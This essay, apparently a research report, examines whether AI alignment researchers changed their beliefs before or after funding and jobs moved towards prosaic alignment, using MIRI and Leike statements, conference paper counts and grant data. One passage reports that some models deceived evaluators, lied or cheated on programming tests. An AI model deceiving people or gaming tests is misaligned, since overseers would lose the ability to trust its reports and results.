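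The loss of confidence in 2020 came while MIRI was well funded. It had received about $6.4 million that year, more than two thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, and MIRI (2020) described its funding situation as "good" in the announcement that reported the failure. Soares said that work had moved too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive, but he did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. This is good evidence that at least one organisation's beliefs could change without a loss of money, although the donors were supporting MIRI as a whole and might not have cared which programme it pursued.

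MIRI continued its work on agent foundations alongside the newer programme, even after the decision. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, according to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), published that January. By then MIRI had decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research, mainly because of two developments after ChatGPT's release. First, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (released in March 2023) had impressed some staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could build dangerous AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. Second, the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted, notably after its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published an article in *TIME* in March 2023.

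These staff thought the new models supported the prosaic forecast and made successful alignment less likely, because less time remained to work it out. A coder who recorded only whether language models had made someone "more convinced" would group them with researchers who had concluded that alignment was now more feasible.

Jobs changed last. MIRI (2024) announced in June that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would yield significant results in time. Senior staff considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided to part ways with it.

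Losing their jobs did not necessarily change the researchers' beliefs. A little over a month later, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had not secured funding but expected to continue with agent foundations. His main research problem was finding conditions under which an AI system that can modify itself will preserve properties that matter for safety. People inside and outside MIRI had told him that continuing seemed better than switching to something else. MIRI's leaders, by contrast, had changed their view of the work before the jobs disappeared. If Demski had been unable to continue, his departure alone would have made the field's average belief more prosaic, even though he had not changed his mind.

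People in the same organisation can also hold different beliefs. Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, dissented from the new priorities in a footnote to the January 2024 update. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer term and wanted more staff doing empirical work. Soares had said in 2018 that several people wrote the text published under his byline. Coders should therefore attribute an organisation's report only to the people who endorsed it, and record dissent separately.

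### Leike and the results he cites

Jan Leike more clearly credits experimental results for his optimism. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, published on 5 December 2022 while he was working at OpenAI, Leike (2022) defended the company's plan to train models with human feedback, use AI to help people evaluate them, and eventually automate alignment research. ChatGPT had come out five days earlier, but he mentioned it only as an example of a system that researchers could improve step by step, and the main results he cited were older.

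| Result | Date | Why it encouraged Leike |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | It worked on Atari games, although he had thought it reasonably likely to fail |
| Summarisation from human feedback | September 2020 | A language model could learn a goal that nobody can define precisely |
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | Human preference scores rose by far more than the equivalent of a fivefold increase in model size, which would already have amazed him |
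| Self-critiquing models | June 2022 | People found 50 percent more flaws with a model's help |

Leike describes becoming optimistic over more than five years, although an analyst who had only the publication date would probably attribute his optimism to ChatGPT. He says he looked for a complete, permanent solution to alignment "until the rise of LLMs" (large language models), a phrase that does not specify a year. After that he aimed for an AI system just good enough to help with further alignment research, partly because he expected people to find it easier to judge such research than to produce it.

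His employment does not show whether his beliefs or the money came first. MIRI's 2020 report describes him as a DeepMind researcher, and he had moved to OpenAI by the time he wrote the essay. He was also defending his own work, since *My thoughts on OpenAI’s alignment plan* identifies him as an author of the plan, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2022. He could therefore have been justifying his employer's strategy, which would fit the money-first explanation. But he remembers doubting that human feedback would work when he began studying it, and he names results that surprised him. If his memory is accurate, he took up the research before he was confident in it, and the results persuaded him. However, he had helped to produce much of this evidence, and people often find their own results more convincing than outsiders do.

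More resources followed the essay. In July 2023, Jan Leike said on the AXRP podcast (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023) that OpenAI was committing 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within four years. The company was hiring many people, and he particularly wanted machine-learning researchers who had not done much alignment work. The same year he told 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, that the approach was "pretty likely going to work". Newcomers who joined because of that hiring drive may well have taken the job before they had any settled belief about alignment.

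OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, after Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever left. Leike said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed, MIRI reported that June. He remained generally optimistic when he moved to Anthropic, so his optimism did not depend on working for OpenAI, although Anthropic also pursued prosaic alignment.

In January 2026 Leike called himself the most optimistic he had ever been about alignment. *Alignment is not solved* also says that in the first part of 2025 he had become nervous enough to write an internal memo, after models trained heavily by reinforcement learning behaved badly. OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in tests, its o3 lied often, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests.

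Later releases reassured Leike. Anthropic uses one AI agent to try to provoke bad behaviour from a model and another to judge the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude 4 models of 22 May, and Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, was better still. Leike calls the test very imperfect, though the best available. The views he stated publicly in 2022, 2023 and 2026 were all optimistic, so a timeline based on them would miss his doubts in 2025. He mentioned the memo only once he thought it "didn't age well", so readers cannot tell how many similar memos remain private.

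Other statements from 2026 draw more cautious conclusions from similar evidence. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 30 March 2026) accepts that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but finds the improvement too small for the higher stakes. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described current systems as "somewhat aligned", with failures that companies can monitor and work on (*Import AI 461*, Clark, 2026). He thought much better techniques were necessary before AI systems built large parts of their successors. Leike also worked at Anthropic, so an employer alone does not determine what its staff say. The two statements are also compatible, because Leike was mainly assessing whether alignment looks solvable, and Clark whether existing methods are good enough for future systems.

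### Measurable progress or easy problems

In a December 2024 essay, Wentworth interprets the same history as a drift towards easier problems, which he illustrates with his example of Alice and Bob. MIRI makes a related complaint in its January 2024 update, that most of the field works on topics unrelated to the core difficulties or assumes those difficulties away. Neither reports a recent conversion to theory, so their statements are evidence of a continuing disagreement, not of when anyone's beliefs changed.

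Leike agrees that measurable progress attracts researchers, but thinks this is a good reason to choose a problem. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* he argues that conceptual work has no reliable sign of success, because the best available sign is whether other researchers think someone has made progress, and they largely disagree. An experiment at least shows whether a change improved the chosen measure. Even Demski, who remained committed to theory, thought MIRI's secrecy had deprived research of useful feedback and slowed it down.

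The two sides disagree about whether success on today's problems will carry over to systems that people can no longer understand. Leike concedes that it may not, and compares current work to playing a game on "easy mode", where failure would be alarming but success guarantees little. Wentworth's argument is strongest when researchers chose a measure because they could improve it, and Leike's when a result surprised the researchers. Records of what researchers expected before each experiment would help to tell these cases apart, since anyone can call a result surprising afterwards.

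First-person evidence that money or status changed someone's beliefs is scarcer. Ngo's remarks about why he joined OpenAI come closest, but they explain his choice of job rather than a change of belief. Few people would write that they came to believe in an agenda because someone paid them to work on it, and many might not notice if it happened. The lack of such statements is therefore only weak evidence against the money-first explanation.

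Researchers can also change their views while still favouring the same agenda. In 2025, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, shifted his aims for the field from fully reverse-engineering models towards more practical uses. A coding scheme that recorded only which agenda he favoured would show no change.

### Delay, memory and silence

Researchers often publish their views well after forming them. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* allows an unusually exact estimate of this delay, because its author wrote the original for colleagues at Anthropic about a month before publishing it. MIRI shifted much of its effort to new research early in 2017 but did not explain the change at length until November 2018. Even a moderate delay can reverse the apparent order of changes in belief and funding. If beliefs changed three months before funding but researchers took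 six months to publish them, the public record would show funding changing three months before beliefs.

Funders may also hear an argument before it is published, so a grant made shortly before an essay appeared could still be a response to it. Leike, for example, thanked Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, both then at Open Philanthropy, for comments or discussion related to his 2022 essay.

Memory creates a different error, because people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, which makes changes look smaller or earlier. At the end of 2024, MIRI wrote that it had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. But in December 2020 it described a search for better alignment plans. Some staff were leaving at the time, so the later account may be accurate, but it makes the period sound more like the start of an exit than the 2020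 statement did. Leike's memory of having doubted human feedback goes against the usual bias, which makes it somewhat more credible, although a story of overcoming doubt also makes an argument more persuasive.

Dated statements are missing for some of the most useful periods. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) notes that the newsletter was paused between July 2022 and April 2024, a gap that includes the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. From 2018 MIRI also kept most research results private by default, and in 2020 it warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole.

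Having a job can therefore reduce what someone publishes, and Demski planned to write more openly after losing his. At companies that want to explain a strategy and recruit staff, a job may have the opposite effect. Suppose ten researchers favour prosaic work, ten favour theory, and each writes one essay a year. A company then hires five from the prosaic group, and each starts writing three a year. The prosaic share of essays rises from 50 to 67 percent without anyone changing their mind. Counting each person once would avoid this error, but it would still miss people who stop writing.

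Statements by well-known authors are weak evidence of when other researchers changed their minds. Christiano, Leike and Soares led teams and could attract money or jobs to ideas they already held, whereas a new graduate usually has to choose from the positions that exist. Most leaders could therefore have changed their beliefs before the money moved, even if most of the people they hired changed theirs afterwards. Testing this would require a fairly large random sample. If five randomly chosen researchers had all changed their minds before changing jobs, the true share in the field could still be as low as 55 percent, because a share that low would produce five such results in a row about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

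## Topic trends on arXiv, at conferences and on the Alignment Forum

Most researchers never publish an essay about their views on alignment, but they do publish their work. Counting that work by topic and date shows when research output changed. If the money-first explanation is right, output should shift toward prosaic research after funding does and before stated beliefs do. Recent counts of AI safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences all show a sharp rise between 2023 and 2024. These counts are much less useful for dating the field's turn from agent foundations to prosaic work, because the two kinds of research appear largely in different places.

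### How researchers map a literature

An analyst first chooses a corpus, such as every paper accepted at certain conferences, then decides which items count as alignment research, for example by searching for keywords. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, adjusted their search terms until about 90 percent of sampled results were relevant. That figure doesn't measure how many relevant papers the search missed.

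Another method groups papers by their citation links. Toner and Acharya (2022) used it in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They found 42 groups in which at least 5 percent of the papers contained a safety keyword and at least half concerned AI. They cut these to 13 by reading titles, then sampled abstracts and kept eight groups, which contained 15,197 papers. Before they published, an update to the underlying map replaced the groups with similar ones. New papers bring new citation links, so this method can move an old paper to another topic and change a trend years later.

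The next step is to sort the texts by topic. A program can turn each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. A common method, k-means, then places k centres among the vectors, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The goal is to minimise Σ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖², where xᵢ is the vector of text i and μᵢ is the centre of its group. The analyst chooses k in advance and names the groups afterwards, so the groups may not match the categories of interest. Alternatively, a person or a language model can read each text and choose a label from a fixed list, which could include "prosaic" and "agent foundations".

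Finally, the analyst plots each topic's yearly count or its share of the yearly total. A share's growth factor is the topic's growth factor divided by the total's, so if papers on a topic double while all papers quadruple, the topic's share halves.

### Five clusters and a false decline

Kirchner and colleagues used k-means to cluster the Forum posts and arXiv papers they had collected by March 2022. They first converted each title and abstract into 768 numbers with a language model called SPECTER. For the many Forum posts without an abstract, they used the first few paragraphs instead.

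| Cluster | Items | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Basic concepts and formal theory |
| Value alignment | 670 | Learning what people want and preventing AI from acting against it |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning |
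| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI |

The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, about 350 more than the two sources contain, so shares based on them are approximate. Alignment foundations is the cluster closest to agent foundations. Agent alignment is mostly prosaic despite its name, and together with tool alignment it makes up 36 percent of the items. Adding value alignment would raise the prosaic share to 57 percent, but that cluster is mixed. Its most frequent authors include both Christiano and Stuart Armstrong, who wrote more in the foundations cluster than anyone else.

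Kirchner and colleagues charted each cluster's share by year without stating the values, and described alignment foundations as the field's historical origin. If the other clusters developed later, the foundations share must have fallen before the data end, which is eight months before ChatGPT's release. That supports Ngo's view that the turn began earlier. However, the five most frequent authors in the foundations cluster wrote up to 45 percent of it, so one of them changing jobs could have looked like a change in the whole field.

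Their first chart of publications over time contained a false turning point. In it, Forum posts kept increasing, but arXiv papers dropped sharply after 2019. Since applied work tends to appear on arXiv and theory on the Forum, an analyst could have concluded that the field was turning towards theory.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected instead that the decline came from how they had collected papers. They had started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and added later papers by hand from two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own reading, so they had probably missed many recent ones. To check, they trained a classifier to distinguish their 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other AI papers that these cited. On papers held back from training, it scored a random alignment paper above a random paper from the other group about 75 percent of the time. They then applied it to every paper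 in arXiv's artificial-intelligence section and kept those that scored above a chosen threshold. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original number. With these included, the decline disappeared and the number of arXiv papers rose as rapidly as the number of Forum posts.

The corrected series could have the opposite error and overstate growth. If the classifier wrongly accepted 5 percent of irrelevant papers, it would add 500 false matches in a year with 10,000 such papers and 1,000 in a year with 20,000. Alignment research would then appear to grow only because AI research did. The classifier was also trained mainly on older papers, so it may have missed work on newer topics.

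### Safety papers at the large conferences

Complete conference proceedings avoid the problem of a half-updated bibliography. In 2026 a language model used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a similar method on 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 to find out how safety research treats racial harm. Its ten conferences include the same three and others on language processing and AI ethics. In the table, dashes mark years outside the study or without a published count.

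| Year | Safety papers, three conferences | Safety papers, Silva's ten conferences | Safety share, three conferences | All accepted papers, three conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | – | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 34 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | – | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | – | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 160 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 580 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 1,282 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
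| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | – | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The year of the steepest rise depends on whether one uses counts or shares. The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose by 269 in 2024 and by 374 in 2025, but their share rose by 2.6 percentage points in 2024 and by only 1.9 in 2025. The two measures differ because the conferences accepted 38 percent more papers overall in 2025.

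The last row could produce another false turning point. NeurIPS takes place in December, so the 2026 figures cover only two conferences. Treating them as a full year would make growth in safety papers appear to slow from 101 percent to 34 percent.

The trends in counts and shares differ even more for agent foundations. In Silva's classification, agent foundations fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 (6 of 34) to 0.6 percent in 2025 (8 of 1,282). Over the same period, research on understanding models (mostly interpretability) fell from 55.9 to 32.5 percent of safety papers, but grew from 19 papers to about 417. Work on attacking, defending and constraining models grew even faster.

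The counts are consistent with a few people continuing to publish theory while a much larger number of newcomers did prosaic work, although the shares alone might suggest that theorists abandoned their subject. The turnover explanation predicts this pattern, but the counts can't show whether the same people wrote the theory papers in both years. The 2020 share is also based on only six papers, and moving two of them to another category would reduce it from 17.6 to 11.8 percent.

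The three-conference classification contains only 27 papers on agent foundations over eight years, about 1.2 percent of its safety papers. The largest subfields are interpretability (657 papers) and alignment training (457), which shapes a model's behaviour through methods such as human feedback. Conferences are a poor place to look for a turn away from theory because, by Silva's count, more than 80 percent of their safety papers were already about other topics in 2020.

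### Definitions and labelling errors

The two classifications differ for the early years. In the three-conference data, adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them) was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's data, research on understanding models already made up more than half of safety papers in 2020. One likely reason is that Silva counted robustness work as safety only when it concerned language models or AI agents, and classed work on narrow image-recognition models as reliability research.

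A broader definition of safety can produce a largely different set of papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in the two fields. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 venues for safety and ethics keywords. In a test on hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords found 91 percent of safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41 percent. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model check the 11,831 matches, and it rejected almost half, leaving 6,442. Silva compared the two datasets and found 1,882 shared papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety. Silva's initial screening agreed on only 27 percent of these and put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning.

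The definition of the field can also affect when it seems to start growing quickly. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched for papers about AI that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and reviewed 383 of them, most of them peer-reviewed. These papers most often addressed the risk of noisy or unusual data, and publications had grown increasingly since 2016. Juric and colleagues, who also included privacy and fairness, found a significant increase from 2015. In Toner and Acharya's groups, robustness research began to grow quickly around 2017. Silva, who based the definition on the safety frameworks of leading AI companies, places the sharpest change between 2023 and 2024. The older studies could not have found that change because their data end too early. But a definition taken from recent company documents may also fit recent papers better than older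 ones, which would make the rise look steeper than it was.

Even with an agreed definition, classifiers make mistakes. Silva had a second language model relabel a sample of the papers, and the two models chose the same broad subject for 85 percent of them (κ = 0.83). That is good enough to follow a large subfield, but errors matter more for small ones. Silva's data contain 37 papers on agent foundations and 2,145 other safety papers. If 1 percent of the others belonged under agent foundations, the true count would be 58.

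### Work that never reaches a conference

Conference datasets don't include Alignment Forum posts, so they miss most of the theory published there. If researchers start sending conferences work that they would previously have posted on the Forum, the data can appear to show a change of topic when only the venue has changed.

For example, suppose alignment researchers produce 100 theory pieces and 100 prosaic pieces every year, so the true prosaic share stays at 50 percent. In the first year, 10 of the prosaic pieces appear at conferences and everything else appears on the Forum. In the second year, 60 of the prosaic pieces go to conferences. Someone who counts conference papers would see prosaic work grow sixfold, while someone who counts Forum posts would see the prosaic share fall from 47 percent (90 of 190) to 29 percent (40 of 140) and report a turn towards theory.

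Some work went unpublished, such as the results MIRI kept private from 2018. Juric and colleagues suggested that decisions not to publish might help explain why they found so few papers on long-term topics. Even a complete record of conferences, arXiv and the Forum would therefore understate how much theory people were doing.

Conferences also include many authors from outside the alignment community. By 2026, only 150 of 954 safety papers at ICLR and ICML had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. Most of the rest may come from academics who moved into safety from other parts of machine learning, so the trend at these conferences partly reflects machine learning as a whole.

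Counting each post or paper once also gives a solo theorist's post the same weight as a year's work by a large team. Kirchner and colleagues found that one person or a small team usually writes a Forum post, while some arXiv papers have more than 60 authors.

### Which datasets could measure the turn

Measuring the share of alignment research that is prosaic each year requires a dataset that includes both prosaic and non-prosaic work, uses the same collection rules every year, and labels which work is prosaic. No existing dataset does all three.

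A 2026 database contains nearly 4,000 safety papers published since 2020, with tags and summaries written by Anthropic's Claude models. Its compiler started with about 350 papers, gathered some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read the roughly 3,000 it was confident were about safety. This method favours recent papers, because a paper from 2020 cannot cite one from 2023. The database would therefore show growth even if researchers had published the same number of papers each year. It also under-represents blog posts and other work outside arXiv.

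The yearly reviews that began with the 2023 *Shallow review* include Forum posts. *Methodology*, which explains how the reviewers made the 2025 edition, gives about 200 links for 2023, 300 for 2024 and 800 for 2025. The reviewers estimate that the field grows by around 20 percent a year, which would have raised the 300 links to only 360 in 2025. Most of the remaining increase probably reflects a more thorough search, as the reviewers say they "looked harder". They also redraw their categories every year, so an agenda's share can change just because they split it or merged it with another. In 2024 the main division was between controlling and understanding AI, and in 2025 it was between methods that look inside a model and methods that do not.

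| Dataset | Contents | Could it give a prosaic share by year? |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Forum posts and arXiv papers to early 2022 | Yes, with new labels, but only before ChatGPT |
| Three-conference classification | Accepted papers, 2019–2026 | Yes, but only for conferences, where theory is rare |
| Silva | Accepted papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Yes, with the same limitation |
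| Claude-labelled database | Mostly arXiv papers since 2020 | Only after correcting the bias towards recent papers |
| Roytburg and Miller | Conference papers, 2020–2025 | No, because it only separates safety from ethics |
| Yearly reviews | Papers and posts, 2023–2025 | Only if someone re-sorted every edition and allowed for the wider search |

The best option would probably be to extend Kirchner and colleagues' collection to the present, taking every Forum post and searching arXiv in the same way for every year. After merging duplicates, the analyst would label a random sample of items from each year as prosaic, agent foundations, both or neither. About 385 items per year would be enough to estimate each yearly share to within 5 percentage points (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384). The analyst should also report the Forum and arXiv separately, so that readers could see whether a change in the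 combined share came from people moving between them.

### From project to publication

A paper can be published more than a year after researchers decide to start the work. Nobody appears to have measured this delay for alignment research, but conference papers are presented at least six or seven months after they are written. Authors submit to ICLR around the end of September for a meeting the following spring, to ICML in late January for July, and to NeurIPS in May for December.

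Suppose a researcher starts a project in January 2023 and posts early results on the Forum in July. In September, the researcher posts the full paper on arXiv and submits it to ICLR, then presents it there in May 2024, 16 months after starting the project. The project would count towards 2023 on the Forum and arXiv but towards 2024 at the conference.

Rejection can add a much longer delay. The three conferences accept only about 20 to 30 percent of submissions, and their deadlines are about four months apart, so a paper accepted on its third attempt appears roughly eight months later than if it had been accepted on its first. On the Forum, an author can publish as soon as a post is ready. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that safety research often appears first on sites such as arXiv, so by searching mainly peer-reviewed work they would also have dated some of it late.

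These delays affect how to interpret the jump in 2024, when the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 101 to 370. The ICLR 2023 deadline was two months before ChatGPT's release, and the ICML 2023 deadline was only two months after it. The 2024 conferences were the first for which all three deadlines gave researchers enough time to start and finish a project in response to the release. The jump fits a response to ChatGPT in 2023, but it also fits a response to grants and jobs that researchers received in 2022 or 2023.

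Prosaic work is more likely than theoretical work to go through conferences, so its growth appears later than growth in theoretical work would. An analyst who measured beliefs from Forum essays and output from conference papers could find that beliefs changed most of a year before output, even if both had changed on the same day.

### Topics and beliefs

Even a precisely dated paper shows only what its authors worked on. Reward learning, which trains AI systems to infer what people want, includes the human-feedback methods at the centre of prosaic alignment. But Toner and Acharya found that many of the papers in the reward-learning groups they examined had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. An increase in reward-learning papers therefore need not mean that anyone had become more confident about aligning advanced AI.

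Researchers have tried to record motives as well as topics. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that did not state a clear need for safe AI. Silva used a language model to judge from each abstract whether safety was a side note or at least as important as the paper's other goals, and kept 2,182 of 3,172 papers. Two models agreed only moderately on this (κ = 0.46), although a human reviewer agreed with Silva's model in 29 of the 34 disputed cases. Authors also write abstracts partly for peer reviewers. If safety becomes fashionable, they may start to emphasise it in work they would have done anyway, and the number of safety papers will rise even though neither their topics nor their beliefs have changed.

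The 2025 review gives each agenda an "implied optimism", based on the reviewers' best guess. But people can join an agenda without sharing the assumptions behind it. Someone may study interpretability because they expect it to make advanced AI safe, because they doubt anything will and want to find the evidence, or because a supervisor had funding for it. Grants often pay for a specific project, so funding can change a researcher's topic without changing their views.

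Following individual authors would help separate turnover from the other explanations, but most authors in the conference data have only one paper, which can't show a change of topic. Of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's safety and ethics papers, 4,564 (22 percent) wrote more than one.

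## Grant records and company spending

Grant records show that annual funding for AI safety grew from about $9 million in 2017 to roughly $500 million in 2025. They are much less informative about when funders turned towards prosaic research, because grant databases do not record research agendas and AI companies do not publish what they spend on alignment. This makes it hard to tell whether money moved before safety papers multiplied at the 2024 conferences.

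### Annual totals

Stephen McAleese made the broadest compilation, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023, updated in 2025), from the databases of the main philanthropic funds. He counted only work on risks from advanced AI and excluded research on privacy, fairness and disinformation. He also subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, to avoid counting the same money twice.

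McAleese cites estimates of $9 million for 2017 from the Centre for Effective Altruism, $40 million for 2019 from 80,000 Hours, and $10 million to $50 million for 2020 from the philosopher Toby Ord. For 2023, he estimates that Open Philanthropy spent $46 million, the Long-Term Future Fund spent $4.3 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, spent $30 million.

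The table's 2022 figure for Open Philanthropy is the sum of 47 grants listed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" in one copy of its database. Most figures for 2025 and 2026 are best guesses from public information. The 2026 estimate for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is twice what it gave in the first half of that year. The wider estimates for 2025 and 2026 add up giving by the known funders, some of which pass money to one another. The entries for 2015, 2016 and 2021 are individual gifts. A dash marks a missing total.

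| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Other philanthropic funders | Wider estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute, $10M | – |
| 2016 | One grant to UC Berkeley, $5.6M | – | – |
| 2017 | – | – | $9M |
| 2019 | – | – | $40M |
| 2020 | – | – | $10M–50M |
| 2021 | One grant to UC Berkeley, $12M | Two gifts to MIRI, $20M | – |
| 2022 | $72M | FTX Future Fund, $32M by August | – |
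| 2023 | $46M | Survival and Flourishing Fund, $30M; Long-Term Future Fund, $4M | – |
| 2024 | $46M (technical research only) | – | – |
| 2025 | About $400M | Longview, $60M; Macroscopic Ventures, $30M; Survival and Flourishing Fund, $29M | About $550M |
| 2026 (expected) | $1B | Longview, $350M; OpenAI Foundation, $250M; Macroscopic Ventures, $100M | About $1.8B |

The 2026 row is especially uncertain. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports giving just over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. Spending $1 billion on AI safety alone would be a very large increase, and the letter warns that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced about $130 million in grants when someone estimated its total for the year at $250 million. Its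 "AI resilience" programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so only part of that money would go to alignment.

Even figures for a single fund involve judgement. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns each of 89 organisations supported by the Survival and Flourishing Fund to one or two causes, based on the compiler's reading of their websites. AI received about $29 million of the $34 million (86 percent), but this includes policy and advocacy as well as research.

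### How the definition moves the peak

The Open Philanthropy column shows $46 million for both 2023 and 2024, but the match is a coincidence. McAleese's figure for 2023 covers AI safety generally, including forecasting, while Coefficient Giving's figure for 2024 covers only technical research.

One large gift can also change the peak year. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI and other technologies, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million. McAleese left this gift out of his chart, but including it would have given 2021 the largest total of any year before 2026. The Institute did not spend the money in 2021, however, and a commenter on his overview guessed that it would spend far less than $30 million in 2024.

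Including UK and US government money in a spending series would make it jump in 2023 even if no funder had changed its view of prosaic research. In April 2023 the United Kingdom announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. At the exchange rate McAleese uses elsewhere, that is about $128 million, more than the $80 million that the three philanthropic funders he counts spent on AI safety that year. But he describes the taskforce's work as communication about risk, international coordination and regulation. The US National Science Foundation's programme was closer to alignment research. It had $10 million a year in 2023 and 2024, although $5 million of the total came from Open Philanthropy.

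Grants for technical research alone show a different trend again. In October 2024 an analyst spent a few hours sorting the grants in Open Philanthropy's database, mostly by title, and found $28 million for technical AI safety so far that year. Evaluations and benchmarks accounted for 68 percent, or about $19 million. Total technical funding had fallen since its peak in 2022, and funding for everything except evaluations, including interpretability, robustness, theory and training programmes, had fallen by about 80 percent. These figures imply a drop from roughly $45 million to $9 million for that other work.

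The implied 2022 figure of $45 million in that comparison looks about right, since removing the grants whose titles refer to governance or trends in AI from the $72 million leaves $48 million. The 2024 figure of $28 million was incomplete. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that two months of the year remained and that some approved grants were not yet on the website. He called the figure a modest underestimate, but Coefficient Giving later put the full year at $46 million.

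If the missing $18 million was divided like the rest, about $15 million went to work other than evaluations in 2024, 67 percent less than in 2022. If none of it went to evaluations, the fall was 40 percent. The analyst and the funder may also have defined technical research differently. Spending on work other than evaluations therefore probably fell, but the size of the fall depends heavily on grants that nobody outside the organisation could see at the time.

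Whether the decline was a turn away from prosaic research depends on whether evaluations count as prosaic research. They test the kind of systems that companies already build, so they are part of the field's broad shift towards existing models. However, a benchmark of programming ability measures what a model can do and is not a method for aligning it. The Open Philanthropy grantmaker defended such work by arguing that people might invest more in safeguards if they could see what models were capable of. Work on existing systems dominated technical funding in 2024 if evaluations are included, but funding for prosaic alignment had collapsed if they are not.

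Coefficient Giving reports $157 million for technical research in 2025, more than three times the 2024 figure and more than twice everything Open Philanthropy gave under its AI-risk heading in 2022. In data ending in 2024, funding peaks in 2022, but adding another year moves the peak to 2025 and makes 2024 a trough.

The trough is weak evidence of lost confidence in technical research, because a funder short of grantmakers and fundable projects can give an agenda less money even while becoming more convinced of it. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back its giving over the previous year or two. The organisation had struggled to hire people with the right technical knowledge and had been "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. Another grantmaker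 there wrote that the technical team had not had time to open application forms or get to know academics who could work on safety.

In a March 2026 letter about its work in 2025, Coefficient Giving says its staff saw early in 2025 that better AI systems were making empirical safety work more tractable. They concluded that a lack of money and talent now limited progress more than a lack of useful research approaches. They published a detailed call for proposals and simplified approval of the resulting grants. This supports the evidence-first explanation for one funder's decision to expand. But the letter was written after the grants and describes the funder's beliefs, not those of the researchers who applied. The simpler approval process would also have increased spending even if staff's views hadn't changed.

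### The dates of a grant

Money can affect research well before anyone receives it. Once a funder publishes a call for proposals on evaluations, a researcher may drop another project, read the relevant papers and start writing an application. The date of the call is therefore often the best one to use when testing whether money influenced researchers. But the funder must have changed its mind before staff wrote the call, so that date is too late to mark the funder's change.

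The decision comes next, and negotiation and payment often follow. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $6.29 million in grants between May 2023 and March 2024 but paid out $5.36 million. It accepted 159 applications and paid 141 grants. Counting recommendations instead of payments would therefore make the fund's total for those 11 months 17 percent higher.

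Dating funding by its public announcement can put it in the wrong year. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, secured commitments of more than $30 million during 2025 but announced them on 14 January 2026. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the money came from several funders, including Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Adding the announced amount to those funders' own totals would count much of the money twice, once in the wrong year.

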